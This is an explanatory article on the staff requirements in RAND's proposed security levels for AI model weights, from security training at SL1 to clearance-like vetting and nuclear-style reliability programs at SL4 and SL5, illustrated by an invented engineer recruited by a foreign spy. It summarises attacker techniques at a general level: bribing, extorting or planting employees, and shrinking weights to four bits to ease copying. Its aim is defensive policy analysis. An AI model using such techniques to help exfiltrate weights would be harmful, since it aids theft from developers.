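# Personnel security requirements in proposed security levels for AI model weights

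## Model weights, their attackers and the five security levels

Personnel security covers whom an organization trusts with authorized access, what it checks before hiring them, and how it notices when one of them turns against it. Governments have long used it to protect classified information. Since 2024, several published frameworks have applied it to model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. These frameworks define security levels by the attacker each level should stop. The requirements for staff become stricter as the attacker becomes more capable, from a short security course for new employees to vetting modeled on government clearances. One widely used scale comes from RAND, a US research organization.

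### What a thief gets, and who can reach it

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that is often terabytes in size. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, so they hold whatever the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Someone who copies the file avoids that cost and doesn't have to collect the training data or work out the training methods. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

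Customers normally reach such a model through an API, which passes their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them and refuse some. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the API. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that when developers publish a model's weights, people can run it on their own machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of a stolen copy, which nobody can recall. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably a second. It based that count on press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

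A frontier developer, a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day, can lose research ideas to theft as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of theft. A thief can use a weight file immediately, while a stolen training method helps only someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The method can, however, improve every model that person builds afterwards. Stealing a weight file therefore gives the thief most of the value of one model but less of the ability to build its successor.

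An engineer also can't memorize terabytes of weights the way they could an idea, but size is less of an obstacle to theft than it seems. RAND warned that an attacker might copy only four bits of each weight and still get good performance. For a model that uses 16 bits per weight, this shrinks one terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Few outsiders can try to copy the weights directly. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Inside a company, engineers need access to train the model, researchers to train it further for particular purposes, and other staff to keep it running for customers. Even the second of RAND's five levels gives the whole relevant development team access and allows researchers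 to make copies on other servers, as long as the same protections cover them. RAND also noted that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) give their users full access to the weights.

Companies can narrow this access by technical means. For example, RAND suggested a locked-down server on which researchers may run any code they like on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out, such as 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to steal a one-terabyte model. Fifty colluding researchers (RAND's example of a cap on accounts) would need 20 months, or five if they took only four bits per weight. RAND also suggested a much tighter limit of under 1 percent of the weights' size per year for everyone combined. Such limits reduce the number of employees whose honesty matters,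 but some remain, because somebody administers the server and somebody must be able to make a full copy when the company opens a new data center.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND published its report in May 2024. Five of the six authors, including the lead author Sella Nevo, worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, came from the security company Pattern Labs. Their main source was interviews with 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 8 of them in information security; 6 government information security specialists; 6 security industry experts; 4 independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organizations; and 2 experts on insider threats. An insider here is a person with authorized access who misuses it, whether by choice, under pressure or as a planted agent. Two insider-threat experts are few to base personnel recommendations on, and nearly half of the interviewees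 worked for the kind of company that would have to carry those recommendations out.

*Securing AI Model Weights* first defines five categories of operational capacity for attackers, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It then lists 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It includes a technique if there was evidence that it had succeeded in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The techniques range from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to compromising suppliers and armed break-ins. Five of the 38 come under human intelligence, which means working through people: bribing or persuading an employee, extorting one, placing a candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the organization, or getting its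 leaders to approve the access.

Experts then helped score each technique from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation is to use the technique successfully against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attacker who tries many times has better odds. These scores guided which countermeasures went into each security level. A countermeasure first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the technique it counters. For example, if a technique scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, and 3 for OC4, protection against it would first appear at level 4. Eight of the 38 techniques had roughly this profile, infeasible for the three weaker categories but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The authors then used their judgment to revise the lists, consulting the experts repeatedly.

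These scores are less certain than they look. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques, and RAND described the scores as a rough center of opinion, not as true averages. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but their views varied widely on human intelligence operations and the most capable attackers, and the case for deep vetting depends on those two. They did broadly agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put serious effort into reducing it.

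### Five attackers, five levels

The table pairs each attacker category with the corresponding security level (SL), using the 2024 definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. The people, time and money listed are rough upper limits for one operation.

| | Attacker (OC) | People, time and budget | What the attacker starts with | Protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise; days; $1,000 | Nothing | Likely thwarts OC1 |
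| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; weeks; $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Likely thwarts most of OC2 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; months; $1 million. Insiders have far less | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have significant access | Likely thwarts OC3 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions; a year; $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Likely thwarts most of OC4 |
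| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Could plausibly thwart most of OC5 |

OC3 includes both a criminal group with a million dollars but no inside access and an employee with legitimate access but hardly any money or hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, and the measures at SL3 cover both. RAND's example of an insider at this level is a disgruntled employee. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted fits better in OC4 or OC5, since both definitions include human intelligence gathering among the team's skills. A company could therefore reach SL3 and still be vulnerable to a planted agent. SL2 does not account for insiders at all, although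 RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations to which a state gives top priority. The protection promised at SL5 is weaker than at the lower levels, since an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

### Why the lists of measures are only benchmarks

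RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker a system must withstand. It also published a list of measures for each level, including requirements for staff, but it offered the list as a benchmark, an estimate of the minimum that a system at that level would have. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company might reach SL3 with somewhat different measures. It might also adopt nearly everything on the list and still fall short because a spare copy of the weights is on a poorly protected server. Strong defences against hackers also don't make up for weak defences against bribery.

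A separate RAND study, which drew on the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, identified four foundations of a compliance regime: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The benchmarks are at most a draft of the security requirements, and a compliance regime would also need the other three.

The security levels are a draft, and the higher ones are contested. RAND reported that the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The sharpest controversy concerned measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, which probably include intrusive vetting.

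In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models, but with limited connectivity and fixed software. In December 2026 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at SL3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

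### Background checks, clearances and the vetting in between

The background check is the only kind of personnel screening most employers know. The employer, or a firm it pays, checks a candidate's identity, criminal record, education and past jobs using sources open to private companies.

A security clearance is a government decision, made after an official investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the American procedure. A government agency must sponsor the candidate, whose duties must require access to classified information. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire (the SF-86 for national security positions) and may have to give fingerprints. The agency checks identity, citizenship and credit and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. Some agencies grant an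 interim clearance at this point. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects records and, if the position requires it, interviews the candidate, references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations.

The finished file goes to an adjudicator, a trained official who evaluates it against government-wide guidelines known as SEAD 4. Agencies tolerate different risks, so one may reject a candidate whom another would accept. Some also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. After approval, automated checks continue in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and agency-specific information. Clearance holders update the questionnaire every five years and must report certain changes in their lives, as well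 as worrying behavior by others.

Clearances come in three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure could do. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a designation that lets holders of a Top Secret clearance see particular information under separate controls. Top Secret information with this designation, known as TS/SCI, is among the most tightly protected US government information. Walsh and colleagues stress that being eligible isn't enough to get access, because the holder must also need the specific information for the job.

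An AI company cannot order a security clearance for an engineer the way it orders a background check. A private company's weights are ordinarily not classified, however valuable they are, and an engineer who handles nothing else has no duty that requires a clearance. The company can instead do its own clearance-like vetting, with the same questions and interviews but without the government's powers or records.

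Daniel, an invented applicant, wants a job with direct access to the weights. He is a capable engineer with a genuine degree and no criminal record. His CV lists three years at a former employer where he worked for only one. He has gambling debts on his credit cards. Twice a year he flies abroad to see a friendly consultant who pays him well for notes on the AI industry. Daniel has never asked about the consultant's employer, which is a foreign intelligence service.

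A background check confirms the applicant's degree and finds no convictions. If the former employer gives the dates of employment, the check also shows that the applicant exaggerated how long the job lasted. The company may well forgive that, but it doesn't find out about the consultant.

To get a clearance, Daniel would have to answer questions about his debts, travel and foreign contacts, and investigators could check his answers against federal records. His debts would show in his credit history. His trips would probably surface, and the payments might too if a bank had reported them as suspicious. Investigators could then ask Daniel and people who know him whom he visits. But they wouldn't learn whom the consultant works for unless some agency already suspected the consultant. If Daniel lied, his friends knew nothing and the money came in cash, investigators would find only that he is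 in debt, gambles and likes to travel. They could refuse him a clearance because of the debt without ever suspecting espionage.

With clearance-like vetting, the company can ask Daniel the same questions, call his references and, with his consent, obtain a credit report, so this vetting would also reveal the debts. The company cannot search federal records of his travel or of suspicious payments. If he leaves the trips off the form, the company would probably learn of them only if a reference mentioned them.

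Suppose Daniel meets the consultant a year after he starts work. Even the most thorough check before hiring could not find a connection that did not yet exist. Only checks that continue after a clearance, or the company's own monitoring of its staff, might detect it.

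## What each RAND level asks of employees

A company has to keep checking employees after hiring them to know whether they are still honest. RAND's benchmarks include no background checks on employees, before or after hiring, until SL3. Below that level, the company trains its staff and tests whether they follow the rules.

RAND lists most of the requirements for staff under personnel security, but others that affect employees just as much appear under physical security, access control and company policy. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a company at SL4 still gives new employees the short course from SL1.

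### Training and drills at SL1 and SL2

At SL1, a new employee takes a basic course on passwords, remote work and multifactor authentication (proving who you are in two ways, such as a password and a code from a phone). The company expects employees to keep sensitive information on its devices and networks, and trusts them to do so.

At SL2, security training becomes periodic and mandatory for everyone. It covers how outsiders manipulate staff, how to handle passwords and keys, and how to report suspicious activity. Employees also learn never to plug an untrusted cable into a work device; RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. People who manage weight storage learn which configuration errors could expose the weights. The security team sends staff fake phishing messages and teaches those who fall for them. Each device needs monitoring software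 before it can join the internal network, and employees may not use work devices for personal activities.

All these SL2 measures target carelessness, which RAND considers responsible for a large portion of insider risk. A company at SL2 is reasonably prepared for an employee who clicks on a bad link, but has little defence against one who wants to steal. It records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit, which would help investigators after a theft.

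### Why insiders first count at SL3

RAND's two weakest attacker categories, OC1 and OC2, start without access to the organization, so a dishonest employee falls outside both by definition.

Outsiders can also attack through employees, and RAND's experts scored how well each category of attacker could do this. The table gives each score as the chance of success RAND assigned to it, again for a single operation against a company with only basic protection.

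| Technique | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the organization | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting leaders to approve access | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

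Under RAND's rule for assigning countermeasures, defences against bribery and extortion belong at SL3, and defences against planted candidates belong at SL4. RAND puts background checks at SL3, one level below the level at which its experts considered planted candidates a realistic danger.

The low scores for weak attackers are debatable. RAND points out that a petty criminal can discover an employee's address and threaten violence, and an OC2 attacker has up to $10,000, enough for a modest bribe. A chance of "up to 20 percent" can also grow with repeated attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

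Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the RAND scale to research ideas, and their experts gave a different answer, rating attacks through people as highly feasible for all five attacker categories. Part of the difference probably comes from what the attacker is trying to steal, since an engineer can accidentally reveal a training method in conversation.

Leaving insiders out of SL2 makes sense as a decision about how much security that level should provide, but it isn't evidence that employees of a company at SL2 are more trustworthy than anyone else.

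### Background checks and six-monthly screening at SL3

SL3 is the first level at which the company vets its employees. The company does a background check on every employee, and those with access to the weights or any sensitive system also "go through extensive screening every six months". The company also runs an insider threat program, an organized effort to prevent, notice and respond to harm by insiders. RAND refers companies to guides from two US government bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Insider Threat Task Force.

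RAND doesn't define extensive screening. Six months is a short interval between screenings, given that clearance holders update their questionnaire only every five years, with automated checks in between. But a company could call its screening extensive even if it only repeated a search of criminal records, which would catch a new conviction but miss new debts or a new friend abroad. Adding a credit report and an interview would bring the screening much closer to clearance-like vetting.

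The phrase "sensitive systems" is nearly as vague. RAND's SL2 measures treat work on any code or configuration file that affects the system's security as a sensitive interaction. If "sensitive systems" is equally broad, the six-monthly screening covers many engineers who never access the weights.

Much of the program depends on colleagues. Employees learn to recognize recruitment attempts and suspicious behavior, and whom to tell. RAND would prefer the security team to stage some attacks to see whether anyone reports them. In support, it cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information out of their organizations. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest. That is a good reason to train staff, but it also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases. The study also excludes thieves who were never caught.

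To deter theft, the company also tells employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, and it may ask them to sign a statement about the consequences of a breach. RAND suggests warning them that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, whether deliberate or negligent. The threat to prosecute negligence could lead employees to hide mistakes, even though RAND wants them to be able to report a lost laptop without blame at SL2.

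Even at SL3, RAND relies mainly on measures other than vetting to reduce the risk from insiders. It singles out three: giving fewer people access, requiring them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy, and keeping two independent layers of security in case one fails. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company also gives an elite outside team real employee credentials to test what an insider could do. These measures still help when a dishonest employee has passed every check.

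### A nuclear weapons program as the model for SL4

At SL4, RAND splits the insider threat program into two tiers. One covers everyone with access to internal resources, such as the company's network or code, and is at least as strict as the White House's National Insider Threat Policy. The US government requires insider threat programs wherever people handle classified data.

For people with direct access to the weights, RAND wants a program "commensurate with the U.S. Personnel Reliability Program", which the U.S. government uses to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. RAND says only that its version would include some employee monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies, so the U.S. program's rules give a better idea of what RAND had in mind.

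The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual RAND cites, requires a certifying official to judge each candidate. The official first confirms that the candidate is eligible for a security clearance. People with both access and technical knowledge generally need Top Secret eligibility, while those with access alone, such as crane operators, need Secret. An engineer who knows how to run and copy a model would be closer to the first group.

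The official then reads the candidate's personnel file and interviews them, while medical staff review the candidate's health records. Drug testing is mandatory, and some positions in nuclear command and control also require random polygraph examinations. The candidate needs integrity, sound judgment, emotional stability, "allegiance to the United States" and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

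After certification, the official must observe each person's behavior frequently. Everyone in the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and they agree to let officials review information about their lives outside work, including medical, police and credit records. Each person undergoes a new investigation every five years. If a problem comes up, the official can suspend someone for up to three months at first, and up to a year in total, without starting the removal process. Permanent removal requires written reasons and a review by a second official.

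With employees' consent, a company could interview them, review their records, test them for drugs and ask managers to watch for changes in behavior. Temporarily suspending an engineer's access seems particularly useful, because the company could look into a concern without accusing anyone of spying.

Other nuclear requirements transfer badly to AI companies. Nuclear officials need to know about medication and short-term stress because a tired or confused person could cause an accident, but the main danger with weights is theft. A company would also have to decide what counts as a good attitude. RAND warns that someone recruiting insiders might appeal to an employee who thinks AI progress should be slower, but many honest employees also hold that view.

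The clearance investigation, on which the whole program depends, is the hardest part to copy. Clearances are a given in the nuclear program because it was designed for the government's own people. Under a separate instruction, the Department of Defense fills these positions with its military and civilian staff, and uses contractors only when a senior official decides that the work requires them. An AI company has to find a substitute, and RAND's word "commensurate" leaves unclear whether the company's own questions and record checks are enough. But if a company takes the comparison with the nuclear program seriously, clearance-like vetting begins at SL4.

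### Integrity tests, investors and senior staff

RAND also includes occasional integrity testing of employees at SL4 but does not describe the tests. The term can mean a questionnaire about honesty and past conduct, or a staged temptation, such as a fake recruiter who offers an engineer money for a file. RAND concedes that it is unclear how well such tests predict behavior, but justifies them by saying that at least some forms deter misconduct. Tests deter employees only if they know the company runs them, though they need not know when. Deterrence is weaker against a trained agent, who expects to be tested.

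Some people can put the weights at risk without having an account on the company's servers. An investor might push the company into a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, or into adopting that institution's software. At SL4, the company therefore thoroughly vets investors and others in positions of influence. RAND suggests borrowing from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence. They were written for a different purpose, but RAND thinks they can help a company identify which roles and relationships to examine.

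At SL3, employees report security risks to the company's leadership, but this doesn't help if a leader has secretly agreed to give someone access to the weights. At SL4, RAND would bar all third-party access to the weights and wants employees to know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official.

### What TS/SCI equivalence means at SL5

SL5 adds only one entry under personnel security. Senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive materials get counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as guards, to make them harder to threaten or extort. Under physical security, RAND adds two-person integrity, which means nobody may work with the system unless another trusted person is present.

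The entry on compliance with standards, the one that brings clearances to mind, calls for "protection equivalent to that required for TS/SCI". The detailed text applies this to any system that contains the weights or has access to them. For some of the specifications, RAND refers to a government document on building and managing secure rooms for handling TS/SCI information. It advises companies to consult government bodies for the rest, and says "accreditation by the government is not necessary".

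| Requirement for a company at SL5 | Basis in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Guards and counterintelligence support for key people | Explicit at SL5 |
| Nobody alone with the system | Explicit at SL5 |
| Systems protected to the TS/SCI standard | Explicit at SL5 |
| Background checks for all employees | Inherited from SL3 |
| Screening every six months for people with sensitive access | Inherited from SL3 |
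| Reliability program for people with direct access to weights | Inherited from SL4 |
| Integrity tests and vetting of investors | Inherited from SL4 |
| Government clearances for staff | Inferred from the TS/SCI entry |
| Private vetting to the standard of a TS/SCI clearance | Inferred from the TS/SCI entry |

The TS/SCI entry can be read narrowly, as covering only buildings and computers. It refers to systems, and the document it cites is about secure rooms. Accreditation is the government's approval of such a room and is separate from the clearances it grants to people. On this reading, RAND means that a company can build to the government's standard without official approval, and the entry does not address whether staff need clearances.

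On a broader reading, equivalent protection must include equivalent requirements for the people given access. A secure room keeps TS/SCI information safe partly because everyone allowed to handle it has a clearance and a need to know. A company that copied the walls and locks but let in anyone with a clean criminal record would not provide equivalent protection.

RAND's later work supports the narrow reading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include clearances, "or an equivalent verification process", among their level 5 measures for protecting research ideas, and list the standard for secure rooms separately, as a physical measure. Their tables contain only measures that are new or substantially changed from the 2024 benchmarks, so they would have had less reason to add clearances if the 2024 entry had already required cleared staff. This isn't conclusive, since they may have wanted to spell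 out something that the earlier benchmarks only implied.

Other publications treat SL5 as requiring serious vetting but identify no ready-made rule for it. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, later proposed a national program in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which lists personnel security as a key need alongside hardware and software security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to turn SL5 into a full standard, with insider security as one of its four parts.

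The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes five tiers of vetting and monitoring on its *Security Architecture* page, calling them the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance programs. Its *Open Questions* page leaves undecided whether private vetting is enough for SL5 or whether the government has to be involved, which suggests that RAND had not already answered that question.

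The narrow reading fits RAND's words better, but a company at SL5 still needs deep vetting because SL4's reliability program also applies at SL5. That program is a stronger basis for clearance-like vetting than the TS/SCI entry. RAND's method also helps explain why SL5 adds no separate vetting, since planted candidates already count as a feasible attack at SL4. The estimated chance of successfully planting someone in a poorly protected company rises from 40–60 percent for OC4 to over 80 percent for OC5, but the explicit vetting requirements stay the same.

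### Stricter rules for people who carry ideas

The engineers who work with the weights usually also know how the company trained them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add a second set of five levels for research ideas, with much more intrusive rules for staff. A company can choose different levels for its ideas and its weights. In their example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

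At level 2 for ideas, departing employees go through a formal exit procedure, and employees who report security concerns are protected from reprisals. At level 3, the company screens new hires in relevant roles, inspects desks and devices at random, and uses software that learns each user's normal behavior and flags deviations.

Level 4 requirements extend into employees' private lives. Staff with access to the most sensitive ideas must disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion. Those with access to sensitive ideas need approval for foreign travel, and the company reviews papers and social media posts that might touch on its research. A security team combines records of travel, building entry and communications to look for unusual patterns. People in powerful roles must take vacations, partly because a stand-in might notice something wrong.

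At level 5, the company limits access to specific ideas to people with a security clearance from a single country, or equivalent vetting, and does not routinely share those ideas with foreign staff. Employees cannot work on them remotely and may have to live on or next to the site. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call clearances an imperfect defence against planted agents.

### One engineer at four levels

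Suppose a company hires Daniel, an engineer with gambling debts and a generous friend abroad, and gives him access to the model weights. A year later, the friend offers to pay off his debts in return for a copy of the weights.

SL2 requires companies to train employees to recognize phishing messages and to install monitoring software on their laptops, but it does not require companies to check employees' CVs. A researcher may copy the weights to another server if it has the same protections. If the researcher then smuggles a copy out, the log will show that they had access to the weights, but nobody will have been watching for theft by employees.

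At SL3, a background check may have revealed that Daniel exaggerated his time at a former employer. The screening every six months finds his debts if it includes a credit report. His training might help him realize what his friend is doing, and a colleague who hears about the money knows where to report it. Daniel can no longer simply copy the weights, because he has to use software designed to prevent that, but he can still tell his friend how the company trains its models.

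At SL4, Daniel enters the reliability program before he gets direct access. Someone interviews him, reads his records and asks about his debts, and his manager monitors him afterwards. The company could suspend his access until he has dealt with the debts. If a counterintelligence agency is helping and Daniel mentions the friend's name, the agency might recognize it. How hard the company presses him on foreign contacts depends on how closely it has copied the nuclear program. A staged bribe might expose him or make him suspicious of the real one.

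At SL5, Daniel gets guards and someone to call if his friend starts making threats. Under the broad reading of the TS/SCI entry, he also has to list his foreign contacts and trips on a form like the SF-86, where he could lie. Even if he does, another trusted employee is with him whenever he works with the system. To steal the weights at this level, he would have to deceive or recruit that colleague, unless his friend's employer has already placed a second agent in the company.

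## The argument that state attackers make deeper vetting necessary

RAND's requirements for staff become much more intrusive at SL4, the first level meant to stop states. A company that has relied on background checks and six-monthly screening now needs something close to the reliability program for US nuclear weapons. RAND doesn't argue for this step in any one place, but its reports and later work supply most of an argument with four premises:

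1. Capable states can persuade, coerce or plant employees.
2. Strong defences elsewhere do not make up for an open human route.
3. Ordinary checks miss a well-prepared candidate, and they miss anyone whom a state recruits after hiring.
4. Deeper vetting finds some of the people whom ordinary checks miss.

RAND asserts the first two premises directly. It supports the claim about ordinary checks only indirectly, by describing how states prepare candidates. It recommends deeper vetting but doesn't estimate how many spies that would catch, so anyone making the argument has to get the last premise from elsewhere.

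Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only for a company that needs to withstand state attackers. RAND states that its levels do not determine how much security a given model needs. If the theft of a model would do little harm, its developer has no reason to vet anyone for SL4. Calling deeper vetting necessary also implies that no less intrusive measure would work as well, which is the most contested part of the argument.

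### How states reach employees

The first of RAND's five human intelligence techniques is bribery and persuasion, which covers much more than paying for secrets. A recruiter may also ask for a favor or encourage a grievance the employee already has. The employee may not recognize a bribe. In one of RAND's examples, the attacker pays people to try a new product. An engineer who installs that product on a work laptop may have given the attacker access without agreeing to betray anyone.

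Extortionists can threaten an employee or the employee's family with physical, legal or financial harm. A state can jail people, which gives it leverage over employees with relatives in its territory. Attackers can also create leverage by persuading an employee to copy one file that seems harmless, then explaining how serious this was and threatening to report the employee unless the copying continues.

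A state places a candidate by employing and training someone before they apply for the job. This costs more than bribery but gives more reliable access. Many employers select for similar qualities, so the state can train agents long before it picks a target and then make small adjustments for each company.

The remaining two techniques target the organization and its leaders. An attacker can make an investment or a grant that looks innocent and later use it as leverage, or can pay executives to approve access, often in secret. Vetting engineers doesn't prevent either, which is why RAND has a separate requirement to vet investors.

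RAND stresses that foreign spies can pose as anyone when they recruit an employee, and can choose a story that fits the employee's convictions. For example, a spy might pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. The false identity makes cooperation more likely and protects the spy, because an employee who reports the approach can only describe the invented campaigner. It also makes vetting harder, since someone recruited this way could sincerely deny any contact with foreign intelligence, even under a polygraph.

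RAND's examples of candidate placement include Marcus Klingberg and Hanjuan Jin. Klingberg was deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research and passed information about chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union. Jin was a software engineer at Motorola, accused of sending confidential material to China. The cases illustrate how much a trusted technical employee can give away, but they are weak evidence that states plant people in companies. RAND gives each a single line and doesn't show that either was working for a foreign state when hired. Klingberg worked for a government institute rather than a company, and the FBI notice that RAND cites for Jin announces a four-year sentence for stealing trade secrets, which an engineer can do without being a planted agent.

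Public evidence from AI companies is thinner still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier developers have lost research to theft and that other, unknown cases are likely. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Somebody must have had access to the room to hide the device, but its presence doesn't prove that a state had recruited an employee.

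The companies seem worried. The recruitment data firm Revelio Labs counted 33 recruitments for insider-threat work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. These figures are second-hand, taken from *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a repost on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same trend. This hiring is good evidence of what the companies fear, but weaker evidence of what states are doing.

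### What RAND's scores measure

On RAND's five-point scale, bribery and extortion each scored 4 for criminal groups and insiders (OC3) and for ordinary state operations (OC4), and 5 for top-priority state operations (OC5). Planting a job candidate scored 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Since any score above 1 requires a countermeasure, defences against planted candidates start only at SL4.

State attackers therefore matter to the argument mostly because they could plant job candidates. By these scores, a well-funded criminal gang can bribe an engineer about as easily as an ordinary state operation can, so a company worried about bribery has reason to act even before it worries about states.

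The rule also includes a countermeasure for a score of 2 just as it does for a score of 5, without determining how strict the countermeasure should be. The score of 3 for planted candidates therefore justifies some defence against them at SL4, but it doesn't establish whether that should be a longer interview or a full investigation of the candidate's life.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A score of 5 for candidate placement therefore means a better than 80 percent chance of getting an agent into a useful position, not of stealing the weights. The scores are for a company with only basic protection and no background checks, and they don't include an estimate of how much vetting would lower the chance of success.

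At such a company, an ordinary state operation would often have easier options. Nine of the 33 other techniques score 5 for OC4, including tricking employees into revealing their passwords, exploiting unknown software flaws and compromising suppliers. None of the five human intelligence techniques scores that high. Recruiting or planting an employee becomes attractive mainly once the company has closed the easier routes, as it would while working toward SL4. For OC5, all five human intelligence techniques score 5. Only one other of RAND's nine categories, running unauthorized code on the company's systems, has the top score for every technique.

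RAND thinks its estimates may well be too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The small number of known cases is therefore not reassuring. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the estimates against the cases said to support them.

### Whether other defences can compensate

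RAND treats the human route separately because different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights. Suppose a state has an 80 percent chance of success by hacking a company and a 70 percent chance by recruiting someone there (both numbers are invented). If the two attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 94 percent of the time. If the company then spends enough on its networks to cut the chance of a successful hack to 5 percent, the state still succeeds about 72 percent of the time. Further spending on networks can't bring that below 70 percent.

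This calculation treats recruitment as the whole theft, but in RAND's scoring it is usually one step. A recruited engineer still has to get a very large file out of the building or off the network. If the company's systems give a dishonest engineer only a 2 percent chance of doing that, the whole attack succeeds 1.4 percent of the time.

Other defences can therefore compensate only if they also work against insiders. A firewall that keeps strangers out does not stop an employee who is already inside, but a limit on how much data can leave a server applies to employees too. RAND's claim is right about defences like the firewall and too strong for defences like the data limit.

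### What ordinary checks miss

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary background checks may not stop infiltrators aligned with a state. Its priorities for the field, drawn from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both this report and RAND's, so it isn't independent support for RAND's position. Lahav's company, Irregular, also sells security services to AI companies, as the paper discloses.

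The reasoning is more persuasive than the endorsement. A state with years to prepare can choose someone with a real degree and no convictions, who would pass a background check. The check still has some value because attackers have to find such a person, and those with less time or money may fail.

A check before hiring cannot catch someone whom a state recruits later, but the screening every six months at SL3 might. Thorough screening has a fair chance of revealing new debts or a new criminal charge, but is much less likely to reveal secret payments, undisclosed trips or threats against a relative abroad.

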